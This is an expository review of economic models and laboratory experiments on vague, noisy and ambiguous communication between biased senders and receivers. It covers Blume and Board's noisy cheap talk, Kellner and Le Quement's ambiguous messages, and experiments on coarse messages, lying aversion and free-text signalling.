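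Blume and Board mention a related prediction by Pinker, Nowak and Lee that people speak less directly when their conflict is greater, because indirect speech lets them deny what they meant. The speaker in Pinker, Nowak and Lee's account worries about how a hostile listener might use a plain statement. The builder doesn't face that danger and is vague only because she wants the owner to be partly persuaded.

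### More than two types

With more types, Blume and Board consider equilibria in which worse roofs never lead to lower reports. They prove that in such an equilibrium, two types can share a report only if it is 0 or 1. Unlike in Crawford and Sobel's model, each type in between has its own report, yet all of these types are intentionally vague.

To prove this, suppose the damage is 0.5 and the bias is 0.1. The owner wants to spend 0.5, which is also what the builder would want if the damage were 0.4. Because the owner's spending rises with his reading, a lower spending target calls for a lower report. So, with his response held fixed, the owner would want the builder to send a lower figure than the one she chooses. The same argument applies to any type whose report lies strictly between 0 and 1.

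The rule that more bias brings more vagueness only partly carries over. If the owner's response stays fixed, each type still wants to raise its report when the bias rises. But when several types raise their reports, his response changes, and some types may then want to lower theirs again. The report he would like from each type also shifts, so a higher report is not necessarily vaguer.

Noise can also reduce the number of distinct reports. In one example there are nine equally likely, equally spaced types, the bias is 0.03 and $\sigma$ is 0.3. The lowest three types all report 0, the highest four all report 1, and the other two each have their own report. If the types run from 0 to 1, neighbours are 0.125 apart. The bias is less than half that gap, so with precise language every type could identify itself.

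In another example, noise lets the builder report more precisely. There are four types, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the bias is 0.2. Without noise they can't all identify themselves, because a builder with a perfect roof wants 0.2 spent, which is closer to 1/3 than to 0, so he would rather pass for the next type up. With $\sigma=0.2$, Blume and Board find an equilibrium in which all four types send different reports. To get it, they assume that each type is ten times as likely as the one below it, so the owner is already 90% sure that the roof is of the worst type. As with two types, noise helps when the owner starts out expecting serious damage and the builder with a better roof wants to correct him a little.

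He can't reliably tell the types apart even when they send different reports, because the bell curves overlap. Precise language also conveys some information in this example, since it allows one message for the two lower types and another for the two higher ones. At a bias of 0.2, a builder with damage of 1/3 wants 0.53 spent. The lower message gets her 0.30 and the higher one 0.97, so she prefers the lower. The example therefore proves that noise can make separation possible, but not that noise improves on the best precise equilibrium.

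The last example has four types and no bias. When $\sigma$ is 0.1, the builder can give each type its own report. When $\sigma$ is 1, the noise is as wide as the whole scale, and a report in the middle would be so easy to confuse with its neighbours that she does better to move it to the nearer end. So the second-lowest type joins the lowest at 0, and the second-highest joins the highest at 1. She has no wish to hide anything, and both she and the owner would gain from less noise, as Lipman's theorem implies. Blume and Board compare this with work by Nowak, Krakauer and Dress, who found that when people may confuse similar signals, the best language uses only a few signals for a few valuable concepts.

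### A vague language and a vague speaker

Blume and Board claim that a noisy language can help both parties compared with a precise one, as it does at a bias of 0.6. They separately claim that, within a noisy language, the builder often makes her report harder to distinguish than she has to, and that the owner, given how he responds, would rather she didn't.

The main example has a bias of one half. With the owner's equilibrium response held fixed, if the builder reports 0.26 for sound roofs, the owner's average loss on them is 0.32 and hers is 0.072. If she reported 0 instead, his would fall to 0.20 and hers would rise to 0.083. The added vagueness therefore reduces her loss only slightly and increases his by more than ten times as much.

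But the owner would respond differently if he knew that the builder had become plainer, so the comparison doesn't tell us whether he would be better off if she couldn't be vague. To find out, suppose she may report only 0 or 1, with the same noise. At a bias of one half, she then reports a sound roof as 0, because 1 would lead him to spend far too much. His average loss falls from 0.125 to 0.092. She gains as much as he does on average, so before inspecting the roof she would also prefer to be limited to 0 and 1.

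At a bias of 0.6, this convention breaks down. If the owner took reports of 0 and 1 at face value, adjusting only for noise, a builder with a sound roof would lose 0.144 by reporting 0 and only 0.110 by reporting 1, so she would exaggerate. Being able to report 0.52 lets her avoid both extremes, and the owner loses 0.158, less than the 0.188 he would lose under pooling. Holding his response fixed, he would still prefer a lower report from her, but banning intermediate reports would leave him worse off.

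So the builder's added vagueness sometimes just leaves both of them worse off, and sometimes they couldn't communicate at all without it. The listener dislikes the vagueness when he hears it in either case, so his dislike doesn't show which case it is.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The argument depends heavily on the bell curve. Under it, every reading is possible after every report, so the owner never becomes certain and never catches the builder deviating. He also grows gradually more convinced as his reading rises, so she can aim to persuade him only partly.

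Suppose instead that his reading always fell within 0.2 of her report and was equally likely to be anywhere in that range. He would then be certain of the type, except where the two ranges overlapped. There he would learn nothing and spend $\theta$. If the builder with a sound roof switched to the other type's report, the reading would be just as likely as before to fall in the overlap. The only change would be that the owner spent 1 whenever he would have spent 0. She would prefer that at any bias above one half, so communication would be impossible if each type sent a single report, even in the case where the earlier noise had made it possible.

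Other kinds of noise can work much better than the bell curve. Suppose again that $\theta=\tfrac34$ and the bias is 0.6, but that the channel is the one used by Blume and colleagues and replaces one message in twelve with a random one. If the builder keeps the reserved message for ruined roofs and picks any other at random for sound ones, the owner spends 1 after the reserved message and 0.2 after any other. When the roof is sound, the builder's target of 0.6 is exactly halfway between these amounts, so she has no reason to lie. The owner's average loss is 0.05, compared with 0.158 under the bell curve. The builder cannot be slightly vague with this kind of noise, because a message is either replaced or not, and no message is closer to the reserved one than another.

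Neither kind of noise is obviously a better model of speech. Misunderstandings in conversation are usually close to what the speaker meant, which favours the bell curve, but nobody has shown that they follow one. Blume and Board cite a study by Reiter and Sripada in which people's interpretations of "knowing Java" ranged from having heard of the programming language to being able to write complex programs in it. Interpretations that vary so widely, with some far more common than others, may not follow a bell curve.

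The builder can't change $\sigma$ in this model. Blume and Board contrast it with Dewan and Myatt's model of political leadership, in which leaders choose how clearly they speak and may obfuscate to keep their listeners from turning to rivals. If the builder could secretly remove the noise, she would do so for both kinds of roof, so the objection about speaking clearly in secret applies here too.

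Blume and Board also assume that the owner knows the builder's bias. He can therefore work out exactly where she centres her report on a sound roof, so her vagueness never misleads him about the odds. If he wrongly thought she was unbiased, he would expect sound roofs to produce a report of 0. In the example with a bias of one half, she would then send 0.23, and his average loss would be 0.123. That is slightly less than the 0.125 he loses when he knows her bias, because she shifts her report less when he believes she is unbiased. Not knowing the direction of her bias would be a more serious problem. A builder who wanted less spent would report sound roofs plainly and be vague about ruined ones, and Blume and Board don't analyse an owner who can't tell which kind of builder he has.

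Her preferences matter as much as what he knows about them. Noise helps because a builder with a sound roof wants him to spend a moderate amount. If her bias were 1 or more, she would want him to spend as much as possible on every roof, and no amount of noise would make her report different roofs differently. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) makes the same point about applicants who always want approval. Noise can't reduce their conflict with the evaluator, but when applying is costly, noise can discourage unqualified applicants from trying to impress.

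Finally, pooling remains an equilibrium whatever the noise. De Jaegher and van Rooij discuss ruling out such equilibria by asking what a receiver would infer from an unexpected message. That approach cannot rule out pooling here, because noise that follows a bell curve can produce any reading, so no reading is unexpected.

Blume and Board offer two other arguments. The first concerns sets of strategies that contain every best reply to the strategies in them. An equilibrium with communication forms such a set on its own, because each party has only one best reply to the other. Under pooling, every report is a best reply, so any such set that contains pooling also contains the communicative equilibrium and is therefore not minimal. The second uses the gradual adjustment described above, under which pooling at 1 is unstable if the bias is below $\theta$ and stable if it is above.

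Noise makes communication possible only when the bias is below $\theta$, so both arguments support communication in exactly the cases where precise language fails. This matters if, as De Jaegher and van Rooij argue, an account of how people learn to communicate should start from pooling. Once the builder's report on a sound roof falls slightly below 1, she wants to lower it further, and the two of them move away from pooling on their own.

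When the bias is above $\theta$, the two arguments give different results. At $\theta=0.1$ and a bias of 0.13, only the first rules out pooling. If the owner initially expects a report of 0.2 for a sound roof, the builder's report for a sound roof drifts down to 0, and she speaks as plainly as the noise allows. If he initially expects 0.4, it drifts up to 1 and he learns nothing.

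## Ambiguous messages to a listener who fears the worst

In the models with noise, the owner knows how often messages go astray. Even without a faulty channel, the builder can let her choice of word depend on a random event whose probabilities nobody knows. The owner dislikes this kind of uncertainty enough to change what he spends.

### Ellsberg's urn

One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 blue ones. A second urn also contains 100 red and blue balls, but in unknown proportions. A player names a colour and wins a prize if he draws it. He may prefer to draw from the first urn whichever colour he names, but no single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify this, because he would have to think that fewer than half of its balls are red and fewer than half are blue. Daniel Ellsberg described such choices in 1961, and economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

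The simplest model of ambiguity aversion is the maxmin rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler formalized in 1989. For each action, the player finds his lowest expected payoff across all the probabilities he considers possible. He then picks the action for which this lowest payoff is highest. The rule is extremely cautious. If the second urn might contain no red balls, he values a bet on red at nothing and would rather take one cent for certain.

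### Two words for each kind of roof

*Endogenous Ambiguity in Cheap Talk* (Kellner and Le Quement, 2017; journal version 2018) adds such an urn to Crawford and Sobel's game. The builder inspects the roof and privately draws a ball. The ball's colour has nothing to do with the roof, and neither party knows how many balls are red. The owner follows the maxmin rule.

With a bias of 0.1, the best precise language puts the border between "slight" and "considerable" at 0.3. Their construction allows a border at 0.4 if the builder has two words for each side and uses them in a particular way.

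| Damage | After a red ball | After a blue ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.35 | "slight" | "minor" |
| 0.35 to 0.4 | "minor" | "slight" |
| 0.4 to 0.85 | "considerable" | "substantial" |
| 0.85 to 1 | "substantial" | "considerable" |

When the owner hears "considerable", he knows the damage is above 0.4. It is between 0.4 and 0.85 if the ball was red and between 0.85 and 1 if it was blue, but he can't tell how likely either colour is. His expected loss depends on the colour.

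| Owner spends | Expected loss if red | Expected loss if blue | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0225 | 0.0525 | 0.0525 |
| 0.75 | 0.0325 | 0.0325 | 0.0325 |
| 0.80 | 0.0475 | 0.0175 | 0.0475 |

He spends 0.75, where the two losses are equal. If he spent less, he would be more exposed to severe damage, and if he spent more, he would be more exposed to moderate damage. "Substantial" only swaps the two columns, so he spends 0.75 after that word too. In general, if a pair of words covers damage from $l$ to $h$ and the builder swaps them at $c$, the two losses are equal when he spends

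$$a=\frac{l+h+c}{3}.$$

For the lower pair, this gives 0.25.

An owner who thought both colours equally likely would spend the midpoints, 0.2 and 0.7. The cautious owner spends 0.05 more because he gives the narrow range at the top of each pair as much weight as the wide range below it, even though far fewer roofs fall in the narrow range.

That extra 0.05 makes the new border credible. A builder who finds damage of exactly 0.4 wants the owner to spend 0.5, which is halfway between the two amounts he might spend, 0.25 and 0.75, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. If the two amounts were 0.2 and 0.7, she would prefer 0.7 and exaggerate. The owner's caution halves the gap between them, so she reports as a builder with a bias of 0.05 would report to an ordinary owner.

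However, she has no positive reason to consult the ball. Both words in a pair lead to the same spending, so she is indifferent between them. If she ignored the ball and the owner found out, he could infer a definite range of damage from each word and would respond to it differently. De Jaegher and van Rooij objected to this kind of indifference in the case of Juliet's random wording.

### Who gains, and by what measure

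| | Owner's average loss | Builder's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Precise words, border at 0.3 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |
| Ambiguous words, cautious owner | 0.0258 | 0.0258 |
| Ambiguous words, owner spends the midpoints (not an equilibrium) | 0.0233 | 0.0333 |

Both parties do better with the ambiguous words. The owner now overspends by 0.05 on average, which adds 0.0025 to his loss, but the better-placed border reduces his loss by more than that. Noise with known probabilities could reduce his loss only to 0.0300 at this bias. That limit applies to an owner who minimises his expected loss after each message, which the cautious owner doesn't do.

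Kellner and Le Quement prove that every precise equilibrium in which messages affect spending has an ambiguous counterpart that is better for both parties. They measure the owner's welfare by "consistent planning" utility, which is the average payoff he expects before hearing anything, knowing he will react cautiously. In the example, this payoff doesn't depend on the contents of the urn, because he spends the same after both words in a pair.

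The builder does better on average, but once she has inspected the roof, she would prefer the old precise language if the damage is below 0.1 or between 0.35 and 0.6, which covers 35% of roofs. The two parties also no longer agree on the best language. If the builder moved the points at which she swaps words so that the owner overspent by 0.07, with the border at 0.44, her average loss would fall further, to 0.0226, while his would rise to 0.0266.

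Ambiguity can even help the builder at the owner's expense. Suppose she uses one pair of words for all roofs, swapping them at 0.8, and reveals nothing about which side of any border the roof is on. The owner then spends 0.6 whatever he hears. His average loss is 0.0933 and hers is 0.0833, the reverse of their losses under ordinary pooling. An owner who foresaw this would refuse to listen, and Kellner and Le Quement note that giving him that option rules out the equilibrium.

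When the bias is between a quarter and a third, ambiguous messages can be informative and benefit the builder, even though precise messages convey no information. Both parties can gain as long as the bias is no more than about 0.287.

### What listeners did in the laboratory

The argument depends on the listener changing his response when the odds are unknown. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, tested this with 119 participants in Mannheim and Düsseldorf. Participants guessed a number between 0 and 100 and earned more the closer they came. A computer showed them a star for numbers below 50 and either X or # for higher numbers. The choice between X and # depended on whether the number was above a known cutoff and on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, just as the builder chooses between "considerable" and "substantial". Some participants knew that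 half the balls in the urn were red and half were blue, and others knew nothing about its contents. Some in each group also received help working out the probabilities, which made no significant difference.

After X or #, someone who thinks both colours equally likely should guess 75 whatever the cutoff. Someone who follows the maxmin rule should guess about 66 when the cutoff is 54, 70 when it is 64, 80 when it is 86 and 84 when it is 96.

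A guess near the cutoff may reflect anchoring rather than caution, because people's guesses tend to drift towards any number they have just seen. Kellner and colleagues measured anchoring in separate tasks where the cutoff was irrelevant. They also tested whether participants could update their beliefs correctly when the message was unambiguous. About 48% gave the exact answer at least four times in five, and the main analysis covers only these people. In bets on urns with known and unknown contents, 54% of all participants were ambiguity averse, 28% were neutral and 18% were attracted to ambiguity.

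| Participants proficient at updating | Urn | Rise in guess per 10-point rise in cutoff, beyond anchoring | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity averse | Unknown | 1.26 | 0.61 |
| Ambiguity averse | Half red | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Ambiguity neutral | Unknown | 0.15 | 2.48 |

Only the first of these effects is statistically significant. Kellner and colleagues conclude that ambiguity-averse listeners hedge against unknown odds, and that anchoring adds an effect of similar size. The maxmin rule predicts a rise of 3.5 to 4.2 points, about three times the measured shift. They suggest that participants may have been less cautious than the rule assumes, or that some stuck to a plan made in advance.

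The evidence that ambiguity aversion causes the shift is weaker than the significant results suggest. The estimates for the unknown urn and the half-red urn differ by much less than either standard error. The estimate for neutral participants comes from only 30 decisions and is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one among averse participants. The paper is also inconsistent about how many participants were both averse and proficient at updating. Its percentages imply 32 people, but it counts 60 across the two urns. Participants who were poor at updating made guesses that followed the cutoff whether or not they disliked ambiguity.

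Participants were paid for one randomly selected decision, which raises another difficulty. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) point out in *Randomize at your own Risk* that such a random draw can itself reduce ambiguity if people treat all their decisions as one large gamble. Kellner and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants that the urn's contents might change at any time.

### Where unknown odds could come from

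The builder needs a source of randomness that the owner can't put exact odds on, but the owner doesn't have to be completely ignorant of the odds. A condition that Kellner and Le Quement derive implies that the owner in the roof example would respond the same way even if he knew that between 19% and 81% of the balls were red. In *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024) suggest that a speaker could also leave some discretion to a third party. They acknowledge that controlling uncertainty finely may be hard to reconcile with regarding its probabilities as unknown.

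The mechanism is harder to find in ordinary speech. Kellner and colleagues cite a 1995 speech by Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, after which one newspaper reported doubts about a rate cut and another reported hints of one. The headlines show that people read him differently, but not that he swapped the meanings of two expressions according to some unknown event, as the model requires. An owner who often hired the same builder and inspected the roofs afterwards would also learn how frequently the builder swapped her words, which would reduce the ambiguity.

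### An owner who sticks to his plan

Before the owner hears anything, his best plan under the maxmin rule is to treat "considerable" and "substantial" as synonyms and spend 0.7 after either. The ball then can't affect him, so he faces no ambiguity. He prefers 0.75 only after hearing one of the words. Economists call such a reversal dynamic inconsistency, and the mechanism depends on it. If the builder expected him to keep to his original plan, she would exaggerate at the new border, and the border would move back to 0.3. So he benefits from his caution only if he can't overrule it, or at least if she believes he can't.

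Ambiguity also matters when the sender can commit in advance to a way of producing messages. Bose and Renou (2014) showed how a designer can use ambiguous messages to make people uncertain about each other's private information and so change their behaviour. Beauchêne, Li and Li (2019) showed that ambiguity can help a sender who commits to a rule for persuading a single receiver. Cheng (2020), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, illustrates their result with a politician who wants a voter to keep the status quo. The voter initially prefers a new policy, which may turn out well or badly. With known probabilities, the politician can get him to choose the status quo at most three quarters of the time. But if she reports the truth in a two-word code without telling him which word means what, he fears the worst after either word and always chooses the status quo.

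A voter who made a plan before hearing the word would always choose the new policy. Cheng proves that when both parties follow the maxmin rule and the receiver sticks to his plan, ambiguity never helps the sender. The receiver's plan is also the best response to some set of known odds within the range he considers possible. The sender could have used those odds openly, and her worst case under ambiguity can't be better than the result she would have got by doing so.

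Cheng and colleagues find that ambiguity can still help with less extreme attitudes, but in a different way. In their example, a regulator tests banks and wants to prevent an investor from speculating, which the investor will do if he becomes too sure that the banks are weak. With known odds, the regulator can run a fully informative test at most 75% of the time and must otherwise run one that reveals nothing. A cautious investor who doesn't know the odds worries more about the useless test. In one worked case, this lets the regulator raise the informative test's weight to 78%, and both the regulator and the investor do better. The gain disappears if the regulator knows in advance which test will run. The builder has already seen the ball when she speaks and can't commit to anything, so this result gives no reason to think ambiguity would help her with an owner who keeps to his plan.

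Whether people keep to such plans is partly an empirical question. Kellner and Le Quement cite an experiment by Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort in which more people judged each situation as it stood than stuck to an earlier plan. This result favours Kellner and Le Quement's model.

### An owner who maximises his expected payoff

If the owner thinks both colours equally likely and maximises his expected payoff, the ball has no effect on his spending, and the gain disappears. If he thinks red more likely, he spends different amounts after "considerable" and "substantial", and the builder chooses between the two words without looking at the ball.

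Caution can help even without ambiguous wording. In *Ambiguous Cheap Talk* (2022), the sender doesn't randomise, and the receiver is cautious about the state itself. He chooses a higher action after the same message than an ordinary receiver who expects low values, which again brings him closer to the sender and lets her reveal more. Both models require a listener whose caution pushes him in the direction of the speaker's bias. If the builder's word-swapping points were below the midpoints, not above them, the same caution would make the owner spend less and widen the gap.

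Kellner and Le Quement observe that an owner who doesn't mind ambiguity might therefore want to delegate the decision to someone who does. In the roof example, that would reduce his average loss from 0.0308 to 0.0258. But if he can delegate the decision, he would do better to delegate it to the builder herself. She would spend 0.1 too much on every roof, and his loss would be 0.01.

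## What people do when vague messages are allowed

Experimenters who study vague communication mostly test coarse messages, such as "1, 2 or 3" instead of a single number, and these always arrive as sent. Their experiments therefore can't show whether noise keeps a biased sender honest, or whether she becomes vaguer as her bias grows, as Blume and Board predict. (Kellner and colleagues did test messages with unknown odds, but their sender was a computer.)

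The experiments test the effects of literal meaning, which the models leave out. In a cheap-talk model, a message means whatever the equilibrium makes it mean, so a sender who already has enough messages gains nothing from having more. Real people may also care whether their words are literally true, and some take what they hear at face value. Either habit can make it matter whether coarse messages are available.

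### Ranges where the sender can lie

Wood (2022), in *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness*, tested 42 people at Clemson University, mostly business undergraduates. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a number. The receiver earned most by matching the number the sender had seen, but the sender earned most if the receiver chose two higher.

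In theory, the sender can't convey any information. Suppose she used one message only when she saw 1. The receiver would choose 1 after that message and 3 or 4 after any other. But a sender who saw 1 wants him to choose 3, so she would send a different message. Every other way of grouping the numbers fails for the same reason, so a rational receiver should ignore her and choose 3.

In one version of the game, the sender had to send an exact message, meaning a single number. In the other, she could also say "1, 2 or 3", "2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4 or 5". When Wood measures distances, he treats a range as its middle number.

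| | Exact messages only | Exact messages and ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that were "5" | 51% | 34% |
| Share that were ranges | none | 45% |
| Share that were true | 15% | 57% of the ranges |
| Average distance from message to the number seen | 1.52 | 1.22 |
| Average distance from message to the receiver's choice | 1.30 | 0.98 |

Senders exaggerated less when they could use ranges, and receivers stayed closer to what they heard. Wood concludes that vagueness improved communication.

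Some of these comparisons make ranges look better than they should. A range covers three of the five numbers, so a sender who picked one without looking would tell the truth 60% of the time, compared with 20% for an exact message. The 57% in the table is therefore not evidence of honesty by itself. In the last row, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 3 would also seem to trust ranges more, because he would be two away from "5" but only one away from "3, 4 or 5".

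The exact messages are better evidence because they mean the same thing with or without ranges. Wood found that high exact messages came closer to the truth when ranges were available. Receivers only partly adjusted. Their average choice after one exact message rose from 3.47 to 3.79, but their responses to the others didn't change detectably.

Wood attributes the results to a mixture of limited reasoning and moderate honesty. In his model, the least strategic senders tell the truth and the least strategic receivers believe everything. Slightly more strategic senders expect receivers to believe them and overstate by two. Slightly more strategic receivers expect the overstatement and subtract two, and so on. He estimates that about a third of senders reason one step ahead and 40% reason two steps ahead, while 16% of receivers believe what they hear.

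If a sender has seen 3 and the receiver believes her, she can say "5" and he will choose 5, which is exactly what she wants. If she says "3, 4 or 5", he chooses 4, and she earns 25 cents less. If she says "3", she earns 57 cents less. A moderately honest sender will give up 25 cents to avoid a false statement, but not 57, so she lies if she can send only exact numbers but tells the truth if she can use a range. Wood estimates that about 27% of his participants were at least this honest. His stronger evidence for honesty is how often participants used ranges, and after which numbers. In most versions of his model without honesty, at most 20% of messages are ranges, nearly all of them sent after low numbers.

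Less honest senders also used ranges, mainly when they had seen a low number. These ranges replaced some of the most misleading claims of "5", so the remaining claims of "5" were more accurate.

Wood estimates that receivers became more trusting mainly because the longer list of messages made the game harder to think through, so they took fewer steps of reasoning. On the same estimates, the ranges alone would have made them slightly more sceptical. It is unclear whether the extra trust was good for receivers, because Wood measures communication by how far messages lie from the truth and from the receivers' choices, and neither distance shows how well the choices fitted the truth.

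### Ranges where every message must be true

A college that ranks tenth in the country will probably call itself a "top 10" college. Anyone can look up the ranking, so the college can't claim to be third, but it can still choose how much to reveal. In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) studied this kind of checkable claim in an experiment.

In an experiment in Munich, 158 participants played 15 rounds, with a new partner each time. In each round, the sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and the receiver tried to guess it. The sender earned more the higher the guess was, and the receiver earned more the closer it was to the number. In the flexible version, the sender could disclose any range that contained the number. In the precise version, the sender could disclose only the number itself. In both versions, the sender could stay silent but could not send a false message.

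Fully rational players would reveal everything in either version. A sender with a 5 benefits from saying so. Silence then implies a 4 at most, so a sender with a 4 also reveals it, and the same reasoning applies all the way down the scale.

If some receivers are naive, a sender who wants a high guess can gain from being vague. Suppose her number is 2. In the flexible version, she does best to disclose "2 to 5", the highest range that includes her number. A naive receiver guesses 3.5, the middle of that range. A sophisticated receiver infers that she would have started the range higher if she could, and guesses 2. In the precise version, she can only say "2", which everyone believes, or say nothing, in which case a naive receiver guesses 2.5, the middle of the whole scale.

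The flexible version does have one advantage. Sophisticated receivers can work out the number from every range, whereas in the precise version several low numbers may hide behind the same silence. If half of all receivers are naive, senders with a 0 or a 1 stay silent and the rest disclose. The average squared errors are then:

| Receivers | Flexible version | Precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.29 | 1.42 |
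| Sophisticated | 0 | 0.08 |
| All, if half are naive | 1.15 | 0.75 |

Deversi and colleagues prove that the average error is smaller when senders must be either exact or silent than when they can be vague, whatever the share of naive receivers. Naive receivers gain a lot from exact messages when there are many of them, and when there are few, senders gain so little by staying silent that nearly all of them disclose.

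Most senders behaved much as predicted. In the flexible version, the most common message for every number except 1 was the predicted one, and senders with a 1 usually said nothing. In the precise version, senders with a 0 or a 1 hardly ever disclosed their number, those with a 2 disclosed it 40% of the time, and those with higher numbers did so more than 80% of the time.

The receivers fell into two groups. When senders gave a range or stayed silent in the flexible version, receivers most often guessed the bottom or the middle of the range, and few guessed in between. On average, they guessed a number a quarter of the way up the range, while the true number was only 13% of the way up. Deversi and colleagues class 57% of the receivers as sophisticated because they almost never guessed the middle.

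The evidence for the main prediction is less clear. Receivers' average error was 0.06 smaller in the precise version, with a standard error of 0.11, so the gain was not significant. In the 70% of interactions in which the sender followed the predicted strategy, the gain was 0.16, with a standard error of 0.07, which is significant. Deversi and colleagues describe this restriction as an after-the-fact hypothesis. It is partly justified because much of the difference between the two gains comes from 11 rounds of the precise version in which a sender with a 5 failed to disclose it, a mistake a professional seller would rarely make.

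The result for naive receivers holds even when all senders are included. Their average error was 0.25 smaller in the precise version, with a standard error of 0.11. Sophisticated receivers did slightly worse, but not significantly so.

Receivers also learned. Everyone saw the true number after each round, and the average guess in the flexible version fell from about a third of the way up the range in the first five rounds to about a fifth in the last five, which was still too high. Deversi and colleagues mention a similar experiment by Li and Schipper (2020), in which participants played both roles and reasoned several steps ahead on average. The share of naive receivers therefore probably depends a lot on experience.

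### Why the two results differ

If a sender in either experiment sees a 3 and says the number is between 3 and 5, a receiver who takes the middle of the range chooses 4. In Wood's game, a sender who could not use ranges would probably have claimed to have seen a 5, so the range brings a trusting receiver's choice closer to the truth. In the game of Deversi and colleagues, she would probably have disclosed the 3, so the range moves his choice further from it.

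The effect of coarse messages depends on what senders would do without them. Senders use them instead of exaggerating when nobody can check a claim, but mostly instead of telling the exact truth when checks rule out false claims. Senders with low numbers may also use them instead of staying silent, so sophisticated receivers could be worse off if only exact disclosure is permitted.

Checkability is the most likely reason for the contrast, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Wood's sender wants the receiver to go two too high, while the sender in Munich always wants the highest guess she can get. Wood's participants alternated between the two roles and played only four to six rounds of each version, while those in Munich kept one role for 15 rounds. The researchers also measured success differently. To settle the matter, someone would have to run a single game and vary only whether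 the sender could lie.

Some organisations already act on the second result. Stiftung Warentest, which tests consumer products in Germany, gives each product an exact mark and a verbal grade such as "very good", and manufacturers may not advertise the grade without the mark. Deversi and colleagues point out that such a rule is easier to enforce than a duty to disclose, because a regulator can see a coarse claim but often can't tell whether a silent firm knows anything. They also warn that, unlike their senders, who knew the exact number, an organisation may be unsure of the facts and use a coarse statement to convey its uncertainty. An exact statement would then make readers too confident.

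### Coarse messages instead of lies

Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023), in *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, measured honesty more directly than Wood, who had to infer it from a strategic game. Their task had no receiver to outwit. Each of 231 students saw a random number from 1 to 10, was asked to report it, and received half the reported number in dollars. In one stage, students had to report a single number. In the other, they could report several, and a computer picked one of these at random to set the payment.

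A student who saw a 6 earns $3 by reporting it and $5 by claiming a 10. The reports "6 or 10" and "6, 9 or 10" both include the true number, and they pay an average of $4 and $4.17, respectively.

For 97 of the students, the researchers could see the number drawn but not who had drawn it. In this group, 43.3% lied when they had to report a single number and 30.9% lied when they could report several. Sixteen students lied only when they had to report a single number, and fifteen of these had claimed a 10. They were willing to earn less to report truthfully.

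Reports became less accurate on average, even though there were fewer lies. When vague messages were allowed, students who told the truth in both stages added high numbers to their own. If we count a report as the average of the numbers in it, the group's average report rose from 7.62 to 8.13. The average overstatement rose from about 2.4 to about 2.8, because small overstatements by many truthful students outweighed the lies that disappeared.

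Some people apparently want to be candid as well as truthful. Of the 67 students who told the truth when they could report several numbers, 16 reported a single number below 10, although they could have earned more by also reporting 10.

How students would look to the researchers also mattered. About half of the anonymous students reported several numbers, compared with three quarters of those whose names the researchers knew. The identifiable students also made their motives less obvious. Nearly half of their reports of several numbers were plain intervals such as "6, 7 or 8", compared with fewer than a third among anonymous students whose draws the researchers couldn't see. Combinations that looked designed to maximise the payment were twice as common in that anonymous group.

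A sender who avoids lying this way may still reveal what she is hiding. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (journal version 2011), studied this in a game where a leader and a follower each decide whether to contribute to a joint project. Only the leader knows whether the project's value is zero, middling or high. She decides first and can send a message with her decision. Each player's payoff in points is as follows:

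| Value of the project | Neither contributes | Only this player contributes | Only the other contributes | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Middling | 40 | 30 | 100 | 90 |
| High | 40 | 60 | 160 | 180 |

At the middling value, a player loses 10 points by contributing, whatever the other does. A follower who knows the value is middling will therefore keep his money, and a leader who expects this will keep hers, so each ends up with 40 points. But if the follower knows only that the value is equally likely to be middling or high, he will either lose 10 points or gain 20 by copying a leader who contributes. On average he gains, so he copies her. At the middling value, each then gets 90 points, so the follower is better off not knowing the exact value.

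Serra-Garcia and colleagues ran the game with no messages, with exact messages, and with a choice of exact or coarse messages, with 32 Tilburg University students in each version. When messages had to be exact and the value was middling, leaders sent a false message more than 70% of the time. In 43% of cases, they contributed and called the value high. When leaders could also send coarse messages, they did this in 18% of cases. Many instead said "middling or high" or sent a blank message.

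A leader can hide a middling value with a vague message only by also sending that message when the value is high, and most didn't. When the value was high, leaders contributed and said it was high three quarters of the time. Leaders who contributed said "middling or high" only 15 times in the whole experiment, and the value was high in just two of those cases. A follower who had noticed this pattern would have kept his money after hearing that message.

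Followers still contributed 71% of the time after that message, and 79% of the time after a blank one. They also stopped reacting to plain statements, so they were probably not just naive about vagueness. When a leader contributed and said outright that the value was middling, followers copied her 33% of the time if all messages were exact, and 74% of the time if coarse ones were also available. They seem to have ignored the messages and watched what the leader did. The total payoff was between 86% and 88% of the maximum in all three versions, so coarse messages reduced lying without visibly affecting how well people cooperated.

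### Letting people write what they like

A menu of ranges is a poor substitute for ordinary language. In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) let half of the senders type whatever they wanted and had the other half choose a number on a slider. The 74 participants came from the University of Pittsburgh's subject pool. The sender saw a target between −100 and 100. The receiver earned more the closer his choice was to the target, and the sender earned more the closer that choice was to a point 80 above the target in the first 15 rounds and 40 above it in the last 15.

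At the larger bias, the only equilibrium is pooling. At the smaller one, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reports whether the target is above or below −80, and the receiver chooses 10 if it is above and −90 if it is below. In earlier experiments, senders revealed more than these equilibria predict. Minozzi and Woon suspected that this was because the experiments made people state a number, and that people who could write freely would use coarser messages and reveal less.

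Instead, the receiver's choice correlated more strongly with the target when senders used free text (0.64) than when they used numbers (0.47). Although senders could be as vague as they liked, 72% of the typed messages named an exact target or action. Another 13% used loose wording such as "a medium positive number", 11% contained nothing relevant, and 4% gave a range.

So people seldom came up with the coarse messages that other experimenters put on their menus, at least when the information was a number. Loose wording was about equally common at both levels of bias. This doesn't support the idea that more biased speakers are vaguer, although the larger bias always came first, so practice may have hidden a difference.

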